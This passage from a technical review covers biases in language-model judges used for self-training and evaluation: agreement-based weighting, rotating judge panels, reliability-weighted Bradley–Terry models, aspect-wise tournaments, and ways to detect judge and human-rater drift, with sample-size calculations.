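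CREAM's test does not detect a stable bias. If the current judge and its predecessor both prefer long essays, they agree, C is high, and the model trains on their preference at nearly full strength. Wang and colleagues report that agreement between the models from the first and second rounds reached 92 per cent, while accuracy at ranking labelled pairs never exceeded 70 per cent. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the two judges would both be wrong on at least 26 per cent of them. Some of the agreement comes from the method, since each model learns from its predecessor's verdicts.

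*CREAM* gives the agreement behind the first round as 73 per cent in one place and 39 per cent in another, and a weight below 0.5 would train the model to favour the rejected answers. The accuracy results are still good evidence that softer verdicts slow the build-up of errors, but they don't show that agreement between related judges can correct a shared bias.

### Panels and rotating judges

A panel gives each verdict a wider base. If judge k's bias is a part shared by the whole panel plus a part γ of its own, the average of K judges has the bias

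$$b_{\text{panel}} = b_{\text{shared}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k$$

Averaging judges' scores can remove a bias only if some judges lean the other way. Suppose three judges overrate long essays by one, two and three points. Their average overrates long essays by two points, which is better than the third judge but worse than the first.

Running every judge on every answer is expensive, so *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) has the judges take turns. Its five judges, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote the answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, Qwen gave its own answers 8.02 out of 10, which tied for the highest mark it gave any model, while Claude gave the same answers 5.99.

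The table compares four ways of using B judge calls on each of n questions. σ_a² is the variance between a model's answers to the same question, σ_j² is the variance in average leniency between judges, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. The formulas leave out differences between questions, which affect every method equally. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice with five calls per question.

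| Who marks the answers | Variance of the average mark | Different winner |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | $\sigma_j^2 + (\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2)/nB$ | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | $(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_j^2 + \sigma_e^2)/nB$ | 32.8% |
| All five judges for each answer | $(5\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2)/nB$ | 27.2% |
| Judges in rotation | $(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2)/nB$ | 20.0% |

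With only one judge, adding questions doesn't reduce σ_j². Rotating the judges cancels σ_j² because each judge marks an equal share of the answers. Rotation also leaves room to mark more answers than having all five judges mark each one. On MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions, using a single judge changed the winner in 20 per cent of the trials, while the three panel methods never changed it.

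These tests use the panel's own average as the target, so a bias shared by all five judges counts as part of the right answer, as Zhu and colleagues state. When self-training rotates judges, the same judge should score both candidates in a pair, and the judge should change only between pairs. If a strict judge scores one candidate and a lenient judge scores the other, the difference in strictness decides which candidate wins.

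### Pulling judges together and weighting them

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct each judge separately. Ten models judged one another's answers in pairs, and each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings. A small neural network then adjusted the outcome of each match and the number of points at stake. Its inputs included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same prompt, a possible sign of self-preference. Training used no human labels and pulled each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

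On 100 new prompts, the average spread between judges fell by 63.4 per cent, from about 194 to 71 Elo points, with reductions of 38 to 76 per cent for individual models. The network was trained to make the judges agree, so this result by itself is weak evidence of accuracy. The rise in average correlation with human judgements, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence, though ordinary averaging would probably provide some of this gain. Zhang and colleagues warn that an unusually good judge may get worse, and that the method may reinforce a bias shared by most of the panel.

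Averaging treats weak judges as equal to strong ones. *Who can we trust?* (2026) instead adds a number d for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta_A - \theta_B}{d_k}\right)$$

With d = 4, a quality gap of 1 gives a preference of only 56 per cent, compared with 73 per cent when d = 1. The method fits the scores and each judge's d together from the comparisons alone, so judges with erratic preferences have less influence.

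*Who can we trust?* used eight small open models to rank 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. Fitted separately, the judges' rankings correlated with human scores at between 0.16 (Llama 3.2 3B) and 0.50 (Gemma 2 9B). Pooling all eight with equal weight gave 0.49, slightly below the best single judge. The paper reports that learned weights consistently improved on equal pooling, for both summaries and dialogue. These weights closely tracked how rarely each judge's preferences formed cycles.

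Reliability here still means consistency. If most of the panel prefers long summaries, the fitted scores will partly measure length, and a judge that always prefers the longer summary may get a low d and more influence. The method reduces noise from weak judges but cannot detect a shared bias.

### Asking about one aspect at a time

The judges on a panel can also answer different questions. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockout tournaments between eight candidate answers. In each match, five copies of a model compared the two candidates on different aspects, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and the majority decided which one advanced. Each copy judged the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagreed, a coin toss decided its vote.

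These are the accuracies with GPT-5.2 writing the answers and the smaller GPT-5-mini judging them:

| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on final answers | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Tournament, one general verdict per match | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| Tournament, five general verdicts | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
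| Five aspects, candidates judged one at a time | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Tournament, five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

HMMT is a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. Guan and Du compared the aspect tournament with a majority vote, a reward model and separate approval of each candidate, using three writing models and five tasks. The tournament had the best result in 14 of the 15 cases. Asking five different questions helped much more than repeating a general question five times, which helped only a little. This is probably because a model repeats its oversight when it answers the same question again, but may notice the fault when a different question directs its attention there.

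The method also worked when GPT-5-mini judged its own answers, reaching 64.7 per cent on AIME against 53.3 for a majority vote. That makes it one of the more promising options for self-evaluation. However, the tests only used it to select answers, not to train the model on the winners, and most tasks had definite answers.

In a further experiment, Guan and Du added a judge that favoured concise solutions and gave it three votes. The chosen AIME solutions became 13 to 16 per cent shorter, and accuracy fell by at most three problems in any test. An unnoticed bias towards concision in one of the aspect judges would have the same effect. Voting would not correct a bias that all the aspect judges share.

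### Why a different family may not help

Choosing judges from different model families helps only if their errors differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes by the same model on LLMBar, a test of 419 deliberately misleading answer pairs. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3 per cent with one vote per pair, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, five Qwen3 votes carry about as much information as little more than one independent vote, and five MiniMax votes about as much as 1.3.

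Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent errors would predict. This fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that a five-family committee clearly reduced self-preference on only one of two tests. Developers should therefore choose judges that rarely fail on the same labelled examples.

### Three ways to detect drift

A developer who can't remove a bias can still look for its effects. The first tool is a held-out labelled set, in which people compare answers that are never used in training. The set needs new answers every round, and some comparisons should be between the current model and the original. If every current essay is long, the judge's preference for length no longer decides which of two current essays wins, so the judge may look accurate on current pairs even though the drift has already happened.

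The second tool is a set of frozen answer pairs that the judge compares again each round. The answers stay the same, so a change in the verdicts must come from the judge or the software around it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used fixed answers in a similar way to show that its judge had become more generous.

The third tool is a second judge that isn't used in training. If the training judge prefers the new model more strongly each round and the second judge doesn't, the gap is a warning of preference drift. The second judge also must not be used to decide which version to keep, the way Claude 2 was in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

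The three tools detect different problems:

| Cause of drift | Labelled comparisons with the original model | Frozen pairs | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's preferences change | More errors, if the change is for the worse | Verdicts change | Gap may widen |
| The writer produces more of what a fixed judge overrates | More errors | No change | Gap widens |
| The writer produces more of what both judges overrate | More errors | No change | No warning |

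Only the human labels can reveal the last kind, and only if the labelers don't share the bias. The cheaper tools can run every round, with human checks less often.

### Changing the judge during a project

Replacing a judge with a newer model can look like a change in the answers. Yang and colleagues tested eight judges, four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2, on four fixed datasets. After correction for 18 tests, only the upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B gave a reliable improvement, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar it raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent. On PandaLM, a set of broader comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.9 per cent and the smallest 77.9.

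The better judges still had biases, but weaker ones. Reversing the answer order changed 32.0 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 11.7 to 14.7 per cent of those from the MiniMax models. Harmless padding misled Qwen3-1.7B in 54.7 per cent of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13 per cent.

Before switching judges, a developer should run the old and new ones on the same frozen pairs to measure the effect of the switch. Keeping the raw outputs also helps. In the debate experiments by Yang and colleagues, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record when this happened. Some pairs of judges gained about 30 points in accuracy after debating, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the debate.

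### Human standards that rise

Human labels can drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studied 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters often saw in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. It also rose among the same voters over time, so new, stricter voters can't be the whole explanation.

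Relative judgements were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People became less willing to call either answer acceptable, but they didn't change their minds about which model was better. A project that collects pass-or-fail labels over several months could therefore record a falling pass rate only because its raters became stricter.

Frozen references can correct for changes in raters' strictness. When the study estimated each month's change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The models were frozen, but voters wrote their own questions, which could have become harder. The study checked for this using language, length and difficulty tags, but had no access to the text. A developer who shows raters the same questions and answers each time avoids that uncertainty.

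### How many labels are enough

Small samples miss gradual drift. Suppose a judge's accuracy falls from p₁ = 80 per cent to p₂ = 75 per cent between two rounds, and people label a fresh random sample in each. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each round needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

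labelled comparisons. A fall from 80 to 78 per cent would need about 6,500.

Reusing the same pairs usually takes fewer, because hard and easy pairs no longer vary between the samples. Only pairs on which the judge goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, affect the result. If d is their share, the number needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[d - (p_1-p_2)^2\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

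If the judge newly fails on 10 per cent of the pairs and newly succeeds on 5 per cent, d is 0.15 and about 460 pairs are enough. People also need to label each pair only once. If the judge's results in the two rounds were unrelated, d would be 0.35 and the number of pairs needed would return to 1,090, but a judge normally repeats most of its verdicts.

The saving in labels applies only to detecting changes in the judge. Detecting whether a writer has shifted towards answers that a fixed judge overrates still requires labels on new answers. Each round should be compared with both the first round and the previous one, because a judge that loses two points a round may pass every check between consecutive rounds. With ten independent checks at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent, so a single warning is a reason to collect more labels before discarding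 the model.
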